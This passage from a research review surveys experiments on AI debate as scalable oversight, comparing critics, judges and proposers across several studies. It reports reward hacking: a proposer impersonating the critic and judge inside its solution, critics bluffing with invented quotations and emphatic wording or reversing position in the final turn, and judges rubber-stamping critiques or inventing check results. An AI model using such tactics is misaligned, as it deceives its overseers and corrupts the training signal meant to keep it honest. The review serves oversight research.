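| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

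In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was much better than the judge, and debate brought the judge roughly up to the critic's level. The gpt-oss critic was worse than its judge, so it had nothing to add on average. The smaller Qwen critic and its judge were equally good.

Elasky and colleagues also used a stronger judge to redo the verdicts on the larger Qwen pairing's programs. This judge was the same 122-billion-parameter model that had written the arguments. The judge's score in consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while its score in debate hardly changed (0.833 to 0.837). The gain from debate shrank to 3.3 points, and when the stronger judge was combined with the simpler prompt, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The debate score stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 across all these variations, possibly because the critic's ability limited it.

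For training, the most important change was that judges accepted fewer wrong answers in debate than in consultancy. The share of wrong answers accepted fell from about 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen pairing, from 49% to 22% for Gemini, and from 70% to 47% for Opus. The judges rejected correct answers about as rarely as in consultancy. A proposer trained on the Qwen judge's verdicts would therefore lose reward for many more of its mistakes. By the earlier formula, the useful variance in its reward would be more than three times as large.

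When Elasky and colleagues reviewed puzzles where the judge still accepted a wrong answer, they found that in at least 89% of cases the judge had adopted the proposer's rule and tested it on the proposer's own examples. The critics that missed errors usually did the same. A proposer in training could learn to exploit this by stating a plausible rule and choosing examples that fit it. The initial error rate could then badly understate the eventual damage, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments with faulty checkers.

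### Checking the critique or repeating it

A critic's knowledge helps only if the judge takes it in. Elasky and colleagues argue that judges also have to check whether a critique is right, and that weaker judges tend to treat it as testimony and just summarise it.

Claude Opus read transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample. In the three pairings that gained, the judge did its own work in at least 91% of the debates it judged correctly. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of the consultancies it got right, but in only 31% of the debates and 16% of the cases where it saw just the critic's first message. The figures for Qwen3-4B were 67%, 53% and 25%. No human checked the labels, but a drop from 82% to 16% is too large for small labelling errors to explain.

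A programming problem about trees shows what a useful critique looks like. Given two numbers, n and s, the program must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that none exists. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached when all the other nodes are children of the root. The proposer's program only ruled out totals below n. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs from the problem, added one trivial case, and accepted the program.

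The critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge derived it again and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program built a tree with subtree sizes of 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, so the judge rejected the program. The judge needed only a small example and some addition to confirm the flaw, although finding it required some insight into trees.

In a gpt-oss debate, the critic raised an objection that was even easier to check. It said the program gave the wrong output for n = 0, where the right answer was 1. The program did get this case wrong, though it printed 4, not 0 as the critic claimed. The judge made a table of test cases and wrote that the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1. No such rule existed, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence. Elasky and colleagues present this as a typical case of a judge summarising a critique, which understates the problem, because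 the judge made up the result of its check.

The June post casts doubt on how much even the successful judges were checking. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how often it classifies answers correctly, fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. This was the largest drop of the three pairings reported. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge's behaviour "is likely just rubber stamping", even though they had told the judge to verify the solution itself.

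This is hard to reconcile with a judge that did its own work in 98% of the debates it got right. The judge may trace the code but look for what the critic told it to find. Or the critic may err mostly on hard problems, where the judge would have failed anyway. The critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may share blind spots. A commenter suggested testing critics and judges from different families, and the researchers said they would.

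The distinction matters much more in training than in a one-off evaluation. If the judge follows the critic's stance whatever reasons it gives, the proposer still gets a good signal as long as the critic is usually right. But the critic gets no signal, because an invented objection wins the same verdict as a sound one. A critic rewarded for rejections will then learn to object to everything, and the proposer will lose its signal too. Objecting to correct answers is easier with code than with puzzles. The critics did so on 3% to 11% of programming problems but on less than 2% of puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does looks plausible to a judge that can't run it.

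### One critique, more rounds, and questions from the judge

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases in the three pairings that benefited. The 2024 study also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one. The proposer's reply can change little if the judge has already checked an objection in the first message, and it only adds text to summarise if the judge doesn't check. For Qwen3-4B, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, with no gain in accuracy.

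A single critique also costs less than a full debate. On the puzzles, it cost about $0.76, compared with about $1.55 for a full debate between Opus models. These comparisons don't show whether rebuttals are useful during training, when debaters could learn to use them better.

Letting judges ask questions did not measurably improve their accuracy in two studies, even though a judge knows best what it is unsure about. Khan and colleagues found that human judges who could comment or ask either debater questions after each round had the same accuracy as judges who only read a finished debate. Kenton and colleagues left questions out of their debates because of this result. Elasky and colleagues tried questions in preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B, found no significant effect on accuracy, and left them out too.

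One reason may be that the judge lacks some of the knowledge needed to ask a good question. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, judges could test the consultant only by asking questions, and their most common mistake was failing to draw out the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can find that evidence in the story and already has a reason to bring it up. The null results cover only a few settings, though, and none of the experiments tested whether questions improve the reward used to train debaters.

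### Is this still debate?

A commenter on the June post also objected that the protocol "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a grading model with extra steps. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and nothing rewarded it for winning. The commenter argued that scalable oversight needs tests of the adversarial setting, where one side gains by misleading the judge.

Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial. They had let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, and they want to train models in both this format and a zero-sum one. For the cooperative format, they propose rewarding one side and penalising the other when the two disagree. When the two agree, both would be penalised if they are wrong and get nothing if they are right.

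Without an answer key, however, "both wrong" can only mean that the judge rejected an answer both debaters supported. A judge that trusts their agreement will rarely do that, so the debaters could usually agree on a wrong answer without being penalized. Lechner and colleagues' example of the agreeable responder shows a similar problem.

All of these experiments used free-form debate, in which speakers argue as they like instead of breaking claims down by fixed rules. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the same format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

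Five pairings are too few to establish a rule about when critics help, and the June additions do little to fix that. In each of the original five, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so we can't tell whether the gpt-oss judge failed because it didn't check the critic or because the critic had little to offer. Two of the three successes were on puzzles and both failures were on code, so the type of task may explain part of the difference in results. The tests on the two failing pairings could have missed real gains of 3 to 5 points. All the judges were models, and people may make better use of critiques, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports.

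Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic and judge on a small labelled sample before relying on debate for rewards. This is sensible where labels exist, but developers often have no reliable labels for research plans and experiment designs, the tasks Elasky and colleagues ultimately care about. A critic that beats the judge on code may not beat it on those tasks.

They also didn't train any models, so the critics had no incentive to mislead. Much of the help Opus 4.5 got from the critic's first message came from the critic agreeing with the answer. Opus 4.5 accepted 33 percentage points more of the correct answers with that message than when it saw the answer alone. A critic rewarded only for rejections would have a reason to stop agreeing, much as the critic in DeepMind's mathematics runs stopped conceding.

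## Why did the critic stop improving in a long training run?

The critic in DeepMind's mathematics runs soon stopped conceding, and it seems to have stopped improving about a quarter of the way through training. The proposer's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through and stayed below that of a model trained on an answer key. The weak, frozen judge is the most obvious explanation, but other features of these runs could also have held the critic back, and even the model trained on the answer key reached a plateau.

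### The problems, the models and the measure of the judge

Kenton and colleagues used a private collection of problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. They trained on half the problems and tested on the other half. The judge model solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it, peaking at around 75% with a critic. The judge was therefore weaker than the policy only after training was under way, and then only modestly.

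Critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the penalty for exceeding it grew with the number of extra words. The critic could reason privately at any length before writing. The proposer's solution had no word limit.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's quality with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). It combines four counts: correct answers accepted (TP), incorrect answers rejected (TN), incorrect answers accepted (FP) and correct answers rejected (FN).

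MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of them along with 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.44. If the proposer then learns to get 27 of its 30 wrong answers accepted, the MCC drops to 0, because the judge now accepts 90% of answers whether they are right or wrong. The judge's accuracy falls only from 78% to 66%, which could still look respectable. For single votes, the MCC is the same as the correlation between reward and correctness in the earlier calculations.

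Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. The MCC also depends on how many answers are correct, so it can fall without any hacking, but this effect is small. If the proposer improved from 65% to 75% correct while the judge in the example kept its original error rates, the judge's MCC would fall from 0.45 to 0.43.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

| Training reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
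|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy fell as the judge's MCC declined |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy held, and the MCC stayed stable for much longer |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between judge-only training and RLVR. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that the calculation overstates the certainty because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. They also picked each run's peak using the same test results they reported, which probably makes all three figures slightly too high.

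How accuracy changed after the peak matters more in practice than a two-point difference in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and may easily train for too long. Training a critic for too long would have done little harm.

### How the proposer fooled the judge

One transcript from late in a run without a critic contains a problem about a secretary's in-box. During the day, the boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of the pile in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters could be typed after lunch, given only that letter 8 was typed before lunch.

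The proposer answers 128. It assumes that letter 9 arrives after lunch and is typed first, which leaves one order for each set of untyped letters from 1 to 7. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 may arrive after some of the leftover letters have been typed. Counting these possibilities gives 704.

The proposer's visible solution then continues with reviews of itself. This run had no critic, but one passage is written in the critic's voice, goes through the steps and concludes that "Bob can't find flaws". Other passages imitate the judge and approve the count. The text ends with remarks about an easy win and being rewarded. The judge accepted 128 and explained its decision by restating the proposer's argument.

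This kind of impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The proposer also used an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes claimed the problem was flawed. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was not being trained, so this change came entirely from changes in its input.

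Such tricks may be easier to learn than mathematics because they work on almost any question. With RLVR, the reward was much higher on the training problems than on the test problems. The gap was much smaller with a judge, so what the model learned about getting a high reward from the judge carried over to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the gap grew a lot for RLVR but only a little for the judge. They don't yet have a full explanation.

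They also tried two simpler remedies. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer learned to hack the judge even faster. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner. With a critic, the proposer no longer impersonated anyone late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed.

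### When each side stopped improving

It is hard to tell from rewards alone whether a critic is still learning. The proposer and critic may improve at the same pace, which leaves the win rate flat. The critic's reward can even fall while the critic gets better. If the judge and critic were perfect, the critic's reward would equal the share of wrong solutions, so it would drop from 0.35 to 0.25 as the proposer went from 65% to 75% correct.

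Kenton and colleagues matched saved versions of the proposer and critic against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Later proposers won more often than earlier ones against the same critic until about 40% of training, while later critics did better against the same proposer only until about 25%. After those points, neither side showed a consistent trend, and they did not appear to be cycling through the same strategies.

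This suggests that both sides stalled, but the opponents were only 5% of training apart, so noise could have hidden slow progress. A more sensitive test would compare a critic from a quarter of the way through training with one from the end, using the same proposers. Both tests measure only how many votes a critic wins, which can change without its critiques becoming sounder.

By late training the critic had two main strategies. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. It also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers were meant to be real or complex. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the eight votes, but they sometimes won a few. When the solution was correct, conceding would usually win no votes, so a quibble that won even one was the better choice. Averaging the votes therefore rewards bad critiques,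 although it also gives the critic a finer signal about its good ones.

### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

To check whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability, Kenton and colleagues used a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash as the proposer and trained only the critic. This time they tried two ways of using the answer key in the critic's reward.

In the first version, the critic either supported or criticised each solution and earned a reward when its position was correct, without any input from the judge. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on problems it hadn't trained on. In the second version, the critic earned a reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as refute wrong ones. Its reward rose slowly in this version.

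The first result shows that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it may still have been unable to explain what was wrong. A critic can conclude that an answer is wrong because its private attempt gave a different number, without finding the faulty step. It would then do well in the first version but have little evidence to give the judge in the second.

Progress in the second version can be slow even when the judge is mostly right without help, because the critic then has little reward to gain. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time when the critic takes the correct position and 70% when it takes the wrong one. Switching to the correct position then raises the critic's expected reward by 0.1, compared with 1 in the first version. The earlier formula therefore gives a useful variance a hundred times smaller.

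Neither version reproduces the main runs, in which the critic gained from every rejection, whether or not it was deserved. Kenton and colleagues think that persuading a judge of the truth is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. They did not analyse transcripts from these two experiments, so nobody knows what the model that learned slowly was writing.

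### A noisy judge or a stubborn one

Kenton and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether the judge gave too noisy a signal or too rarely changed its initial assessment.

One of their transcripts shows how noise can arise. The problem asks for the smallest whole number n such that n and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root, each rounded down, are all different. The proposer, prompted to give a wrong answer, says 1024 (the right answer is 4096). The judge at first rounds the eighth root down to 1, which would make all eight numbers different, and asserts that 1024 is the known answer. Much later it recalculates the root as about 2.38, notices that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2, and rejects the solution. Another sample from the same judge could easily have stopped before catching the error and voted the other way.

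There is also evidence that language models resist changing an answer they have already chosen. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that having chosen an answer made models more confident in it, but that they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. The DeepMind judge read the solution and the critique together, so it had no earlier verdict. But in the published transcripts it often worked through the solution before turning to the critique, and it may have settled on a verdict then.

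A judge that gives the same verdict every time it is asked may still change it under pushback. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured consistency and resistance to pushback separately in nine recent models, on tasks such as spotting unsafe or machine-written text. Repeating a question, or changing it in ways that shouldn't matter, altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent at 2%, yet it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pushback. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about 7% on the first challenge, hardly more than from repetition alone. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) found the same pattern in two older judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their verdicts were highly stable when the question was repeated, but 49% reversed when someone argued for the other side.

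In *Jagged Judges*, between 56% and 63% of the verdict changes caused by scripted challenges moved away from the truth, as did 70% of those caused by a model that adapted its arguments. This is partly because a judge that is mostly right has more right verdicts to change than wrong ones. The study used borderline cases and no mathematics, and it challenged judges after they had decided, so its rates can't be applied to the DeepMind judge.

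DeepMind's own preliminary runs are better evidence against the idea that the judge was simply hard to persuade. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. If the judge resisted short, true critiques, then it was swayed by length rather than substance, which is worse for training than a judge that is hard to sway with either.

The judge may also have had good reason to leave its verdict unchanged when the critic found a real flaw, if it couldn't work out the right answer itself. It was instructed to rule only on the final answer, and a flawed argument can still reach the right number, so the judge had to derive the answer to determine whether a gap in the reasoning mattered. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is much harder than confirming a single error, and that it removes some of the theoretical advantage of debate.

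Training already collected eight votes on each of several critiques of the same solution, and these votes could help distinguish between the explanations. If the judge accepts a solution half the time regardless of the critique, the critiques' scores will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. A wider spread would show that the critiques affect the judge's votes, and someone could then check whether the sound critiques score higher.

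| Judge | Votes on one critique | Average for different critiques of one solution | Effect of more votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy but responsive | Split | Higher for sound critiques | Faster learning |
| Stubborn | Nearly unanimous | The same | None |
| Noisy and stubborn | Split | The same, apart from chance | None |
| Swayed by the wrong features | Split or unanimous | Different, but unrelated to soundness | Faster learning of those features |

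A further test would be to give the judge critiques that a mathematician had written and checked. If those reliably changed its judgments, the bottleneck would be the critic's ability to explain. If they didn't, the bottleneck would be the judge, and a better critic would help little.

### Explanations that don't depend on the judge

The word limit was probably not the main problem, because runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar training dynamics and similar peak accuracy. The fatal flaw in the earlier problem about x, y and z also fitted within 100 words. Still, some errors surely need more than 150, and in a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues worry that the limit kept the critic from making some substantive points. A test with a higher limit would be hard to interpret, because at 150 words the critic was already using bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally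 dominated the game.

Training two roles at once also slowed each one down. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the game stable, and each role got only about half of every batch. If learning is proportional to both, each role learned about an eighth as much per step as the proposer did when trained alone. This helps explain why debate took longer to reach its peak. It explains the plateau less well, because a slow learner should still keep improving, and the proposer showed no clear gain over the last 60% of training.

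The critic and the proposer also shared one set of weights, so an update that improved one role could have harmed the other. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they report no run with separate weights, which would double the memory needed. The size of the effect is therefore unknown.

Finally, as the proposer improves, the critic has fewer errors to find, however good the judge is. By the time the critic stopped improving, about three in four solutions were correct.

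### The plateau and the gap to RLVR

RLVR accuracy also levelled off, less than 40% of the way through training. Its reward came from an answer checker, so a noisy or stubborn judge can't have caused that plateau. The policy may have learned what it could from this set of problems, since its reward was by then much higher on the training problems than on new ones. The plateau in the debate runs could have the same cause, so its timing is weak evidence about the judge.

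The difference in peak scores is better evidence. Debate peaked 2.6 points below RLVR, and the judge's errors may have contributed. So may the lower learning rate, divided batch and shared weights, which the RLVR run didn't have. Comparing RLVR with the runs without a critic is cleaner, since both trained a single role and differed mainly in where the reward came from. RLVR peaked 4.7 points higher than those runs, which is a fair estimate of how much relying on this judge alone lowered the peak. The gap widened afterwards as the proposer learned to fool the judge.

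One more run could show how much of the remaining 2.6-point gap comes from the judge and how much from the training arrangement. It would keep the critic, the low learning rate and the shared weights, but reward the proposer using the answer key. The training arrangement would explain the gap if the proposer still stopped near 74.7%, and the judge would explain it if the proposer reached 77.3%.

It is also unclear how much the critic's stall hurt the proposer. Kenton and colleagues would keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment, so a dishonest critic matters to them only if it makes that answer worse. In one experiment, they deliberately weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, which hurt the judge's MCC, but the proposer reached roughly the same peak accuracy as with an ordinary critic.

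In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied a similar question without training any models. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pair. The group simulated training the proposer by picking the highest-scoring of ten solutions, and training the critic by picking the most damaging of ten critiques. On some problems, such as coding problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding an ordinary critic largely fixed this. Picking the most damaging critiques then made almost no further difference. The main experiments covered only 28 problems, and the group says it can't rule out a small benefit.

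These results suggest that a critic could stop improving without harming the proposer much. Yet when Kenton and colleagues used frozen critics in preliminary runs, debate did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Both findings could be true if the critic's main role in a long training run is to keep up with the proposer's new tricks. Arcadia Alignment's method can't show this, because it selects among answers the model already gives, so the proposer has no time to develop new tricks.

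### A rebuttal helps a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also deliberately weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. They then compared three formats: no critic, a critic, and a critic followed by a short rebuttal from the proposer.

The judge's MCC held up best with the rebuttal and worst with no critic, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Training on the weakened judge with a rebuttal nearly matched the accuracy of training on the standard judge with a single critique. Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

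The critic's behaviour helps explain the difference. Against the weakened judge, it mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capitals. This judge was easily swayed. Removing its reasoning seems to have made it less resistant to objections but also less able to tell real ones from invented ones. A rebuttal suits this situation because the proposer can check a quotation against its own solution and point out that it is false.

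In one published example, the proposer is given that y = 3x/4 and x^y = y^x, and correctly finds that x + y = 448/81. The critic urges the judge to look hard at a derivative in the solution, implying that something is wrong there, but names no error. The proposer replies that the derivative is standard and explains what it was for, and the judge accepts the answer.

The proposer also learned to use capitals and accuse the critic in some rebuttals, which Kenton and colleagues say is not what they had hoped for. Even so, the judge focused more on mathematical detail, and the proposer's first answers improved.

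Even with the rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's with a critic. But it declined at a similar rate, and the proposer ended up almost as accurate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast a judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at first, although a low MCC slows training. This fits Rad and colleagues' theory, in which a small but steady reward gap only delays learning, but learning stops if the gap closes.

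In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, later speeches changed very few verdicts. Their critics had not been trained to win, so the proposer had fewer bluffs to answer. How much a rebuttal helps probably also depends on the task. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on coding problems and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where the proposer won more often but chose worse answers.

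## What do debaters learn when forceful wording sways the judge?

DeepMind's critic bluffed when it faced a weakened judge, but a word limit kept the bluffs short, and in some runs the proposer could answer them. In a smaller set of training runs from 2026, the critic always spoke last, and it learned to win largely by sounding severe.

### Harsh critiques and late reversals

Four researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. In one set of runs, the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In a second set, it was the same Qwen model the debaters started from. The researchers compared four kinds of training.

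| Training | Turns | Proposer's reward comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Solution | Judge |
| Short debate | Solution, critique | Judge |
| Long debate | Solution, critique, rebuttal, final critique | Judge |
| RLVR | Solution | Answer key |

With the Llama judge, the proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in all four runs, most with the answer key and least with consultancy, with the two debates in between. With the Qwen judge, the four curves were too close to rank. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

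The judge fared worse than the proposer. After about 50 steps of the long debate, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and to a lesser degree.

The transcripts show that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language, calling it incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof" whether or not anything was wrong with it. In the long debate, it also learned to call the solution correct in its opening critique, which left the proposer no objection to rebut, and then declare it wrong in its final turn. These tactics seemed to sway the Llama judge consistently.

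The debaters' instructions included a note about seeking the truth, but it evidently didn't prevent any of this. The researchers blame the rules of the game. The critic was rewarded for every rejection and faced no penalty for a false objection, and it spoke last in both formats.

The training method may also have contributed. Each step used 64 problems with eight debates on each, and the update compared the rewards of the eight critics on each problem. Each critic attacked a different solution, so a critic facing a wrong solution looked better than one facing a right solution, whatever either wrote. DeepMind avoided this noise by comparing different critiques of the same solution. Comparing across solutions probably favours attacks that work on any solution.

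These results come from a single random seed, although the team says they fit its other experiments. Each piece of writing, including the private reasoning before a turn, was limited to 768 tokens, or somewhat under 600 words. That left little room to find a subtle mistake in a hard problem, so changing tone was an easier way to win. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic could reason privately at any length and still bluffed when the judge was weak enough.

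Wording sways people as well. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one of 68 debates about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side's speeches had been rewritten to use extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or *anchoring*, which exploits readers' tendency to be swayed by what they see first. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Half of the rewrites helped the side that accused the innocent suspect.

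None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself, even though the design made an effect easier to find. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges and had made none of them less favourable. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody in the debate could point out a fallacy that a rewrite had introduced. A trained opponent might point out such fallacies, or it might learn to use the same techniques.

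### Why the proposer still improved

In the long debate with the Llama judge, the proposer kept getting more accurate even after rejection had become the most likely outcome for a correct solution. This can happen because training compares solutions with each other.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 0 |
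| Rejects nearly everything | 8 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 28% | 0.1 |

The second judge is wrong about 72 solutions, but it rewards only correct ones. With one vote per solution, the correlation between reward and correctness is only about 0.15, and about half of all groups of eight solutions would contain no accepted solution, so the proposer would learn nothing from them. But the rewards it does get push it toward correct solutions, whereas it learns nothing from the first judge. Arcadia Alignment likewise notes in a footnote that a proposer's accuracy can rise even if the judge's doesn't, provided that the judge's verdicts are informative on average.

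We can only infer whether this happened in the MATH runs. The researchers suggest that the proposer still had a reason to write the best solution it could, but they plotted only the judge's overall accuracy and how often it rejected correct solutions. They didn't report how often it accepted wrong ones, which also determines the reward gap. One could estimate a rough figure from their curves, but it would be an average over problems, and the proposer learns from differences between solutions to the same problem. For example, a judge that accepted every solution to easy problems and none to hard ones would have a sizable average gap but be useless for training.

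There are other possible explanations. Some Qwen models have improved at mathematics even with random rewards, and the team did not run a random-reward comparison. Consultancy partly fills that role, since it used the same model and judge and improved less. But the researchers admit that they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, and that they were to some extent aiming for a positive result. The token limit could also matter, because a proposer that learns to finish its solution in 768 tokens will score higher without getting better at mathematics.

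If the inference is right, a critic's tricks harm the proposer's training less than the proposer's own tricks do. In DeepMind's runs without a critic, the proposer learned to get wrong answers accepted, so training reinforced its errors. A critic that gets correct answers rejected mostly withholds reward from the proposer. This does serious damage only if the attack works equally well on every solution, because correct and wrong solutions then earn the same reward.

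This complicates monitoring. Suppose a developer checks the judge during training on a few problems with known answers. In the MATH runs, the judge's collapse would have looked like a good reason to stop, even though the proposer was still improving.

### Imitating training by choosing the best of N

One 100-step run of the long debate cost about $250, so repeating several setups with several seeds soon costs thousands of dollars, even with a fairly small model. Outside researchers also can't freely retrain the best proprietary models. Arcadia Alignment's method, *best-of-N*, avoids retraining by selecting among the outputs of fixed models, and takes five steps for each problem.

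1. The proposer writes 50 solutions, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each.
2. The judge reads each pair and answers "yes" (correct) or "no" in a single word. The score is the probability it gave to "yes", as a share of the total for the two words.
3. A simulated critic draws m of the critiques of a solution and uses the one with the lowest score. The average score this produces is the solution's value.
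4. A simulated proposer draws n solutions and submits the one with the highest value.
5. An answer key then gives the probability that the submitted solution is correct.

Setting m or n to 1 leaves that side unoptimised. Nobody has to carry out the draws, because a formula gives the result. If N solutions have ranks from 1 (lowest value) to N, the chance of submitting the one with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

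The first term is the chance that no draw beats that solution, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the submitted solution is among the top ten 89% of the time.

A small example shows how optimising the critic could help. Suppose a right solution scores 0.6 after any critique, while a wrong solution scores 0.7 after 45 of its 50 possible critiques and 0 after the five that expose its flaw. With an unoptimised critic, the wrong solution averages 0.63, so the proposer prefers it. A critic that picks the most damaging of ten critiques finds one of the five about 65% of the time, which cuts the wrong solution's average to 0.24. But this selection rewards any critique that lowers the score, so if five baseless critiques of the right solution lowered the judge's score as much, the right solution's average would fall sharply too.

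### What the critic added

In the main tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote everything and Qwen3.6-35B judged. The 28 problems came from sets of programming tasks, grid puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Arcadia Alignment picked problems that Sonnet solved more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

With no critic, choosing the best of ten or more solutions raised the judge's approval by over 20 percentage points. It also raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming tasks. An unoptimised critic reversed that drop and had a similar effect on the proofs.

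The extra text alone doesn't explain the gains on programming and puzzles. When the proposer could think for as long as the longest debate, it improved, but debate still did better. On the proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate did. The general pattern was the same with other debaters and judges, and on 30 randomly chosen problems.

Optimising the critic made little difference on average, but it helped on five of the ten programming tasks and clearly hurt on at least one. Arcadia Alignment found that the critic was most effective when it gave a specific input on which the program fails. Optimisation helped where some of the 50 critiques included such an input. On the task where it clearly hurt, even the most damaging critique argued only in general terms that the program's search method could miss the best solution.

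One of the published successes is less reassuring than it looks. The task is to write a program that finds the expected number of moves a random walk needs to visit every node of a tree with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. The proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) because it matched the sample case. Two critiques tested it on two arms of length 1, where the formula gives 6. One gave the true value as 6 and concluded that the formula matched by accident, which left the solution with a score of 0.59. The other gave the true value as 4 and called the formula definitively broken, and the score fell to 0.

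The true value is 5. The walker needs one move to reach the first end, one to return to the centre and, on average, three more to reach the other end. So the formula fails on this case, but the winning critique's arithmetic was also wrong. Arcadia Alignment presents the critique as a successful counterexample. The judge had to answer in one word and couldn't check the calculation, so the same confident claim might well have persuaded it to reject a correct formula. When the group let the judge reason before answering on the programming tasks, the group's conclusions about optimising the critic did not change.

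A follow-up comment on the post helps explain the benefit by separating the effect of averaging critiques from the effect of choosing the most damaging ones. An "unoptimised" critic in this procedure is the average of 50 critiques, which makes a solution's score much less noisy. This averaging had a large effect, but choosing the most damaging critiques had very little effect except on programming tasks with a rebuttal.

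This may also help explain a conflict with DeepMind's results. Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic didn't help, while here an unoptimised critic helped a great deal. In the DeepMind training, each solution faced a single critique, scored by eight votes, so the frozen critic could have been as good as Sonnet and still have given a far noisier signal.

### What best-of-N can't show about training

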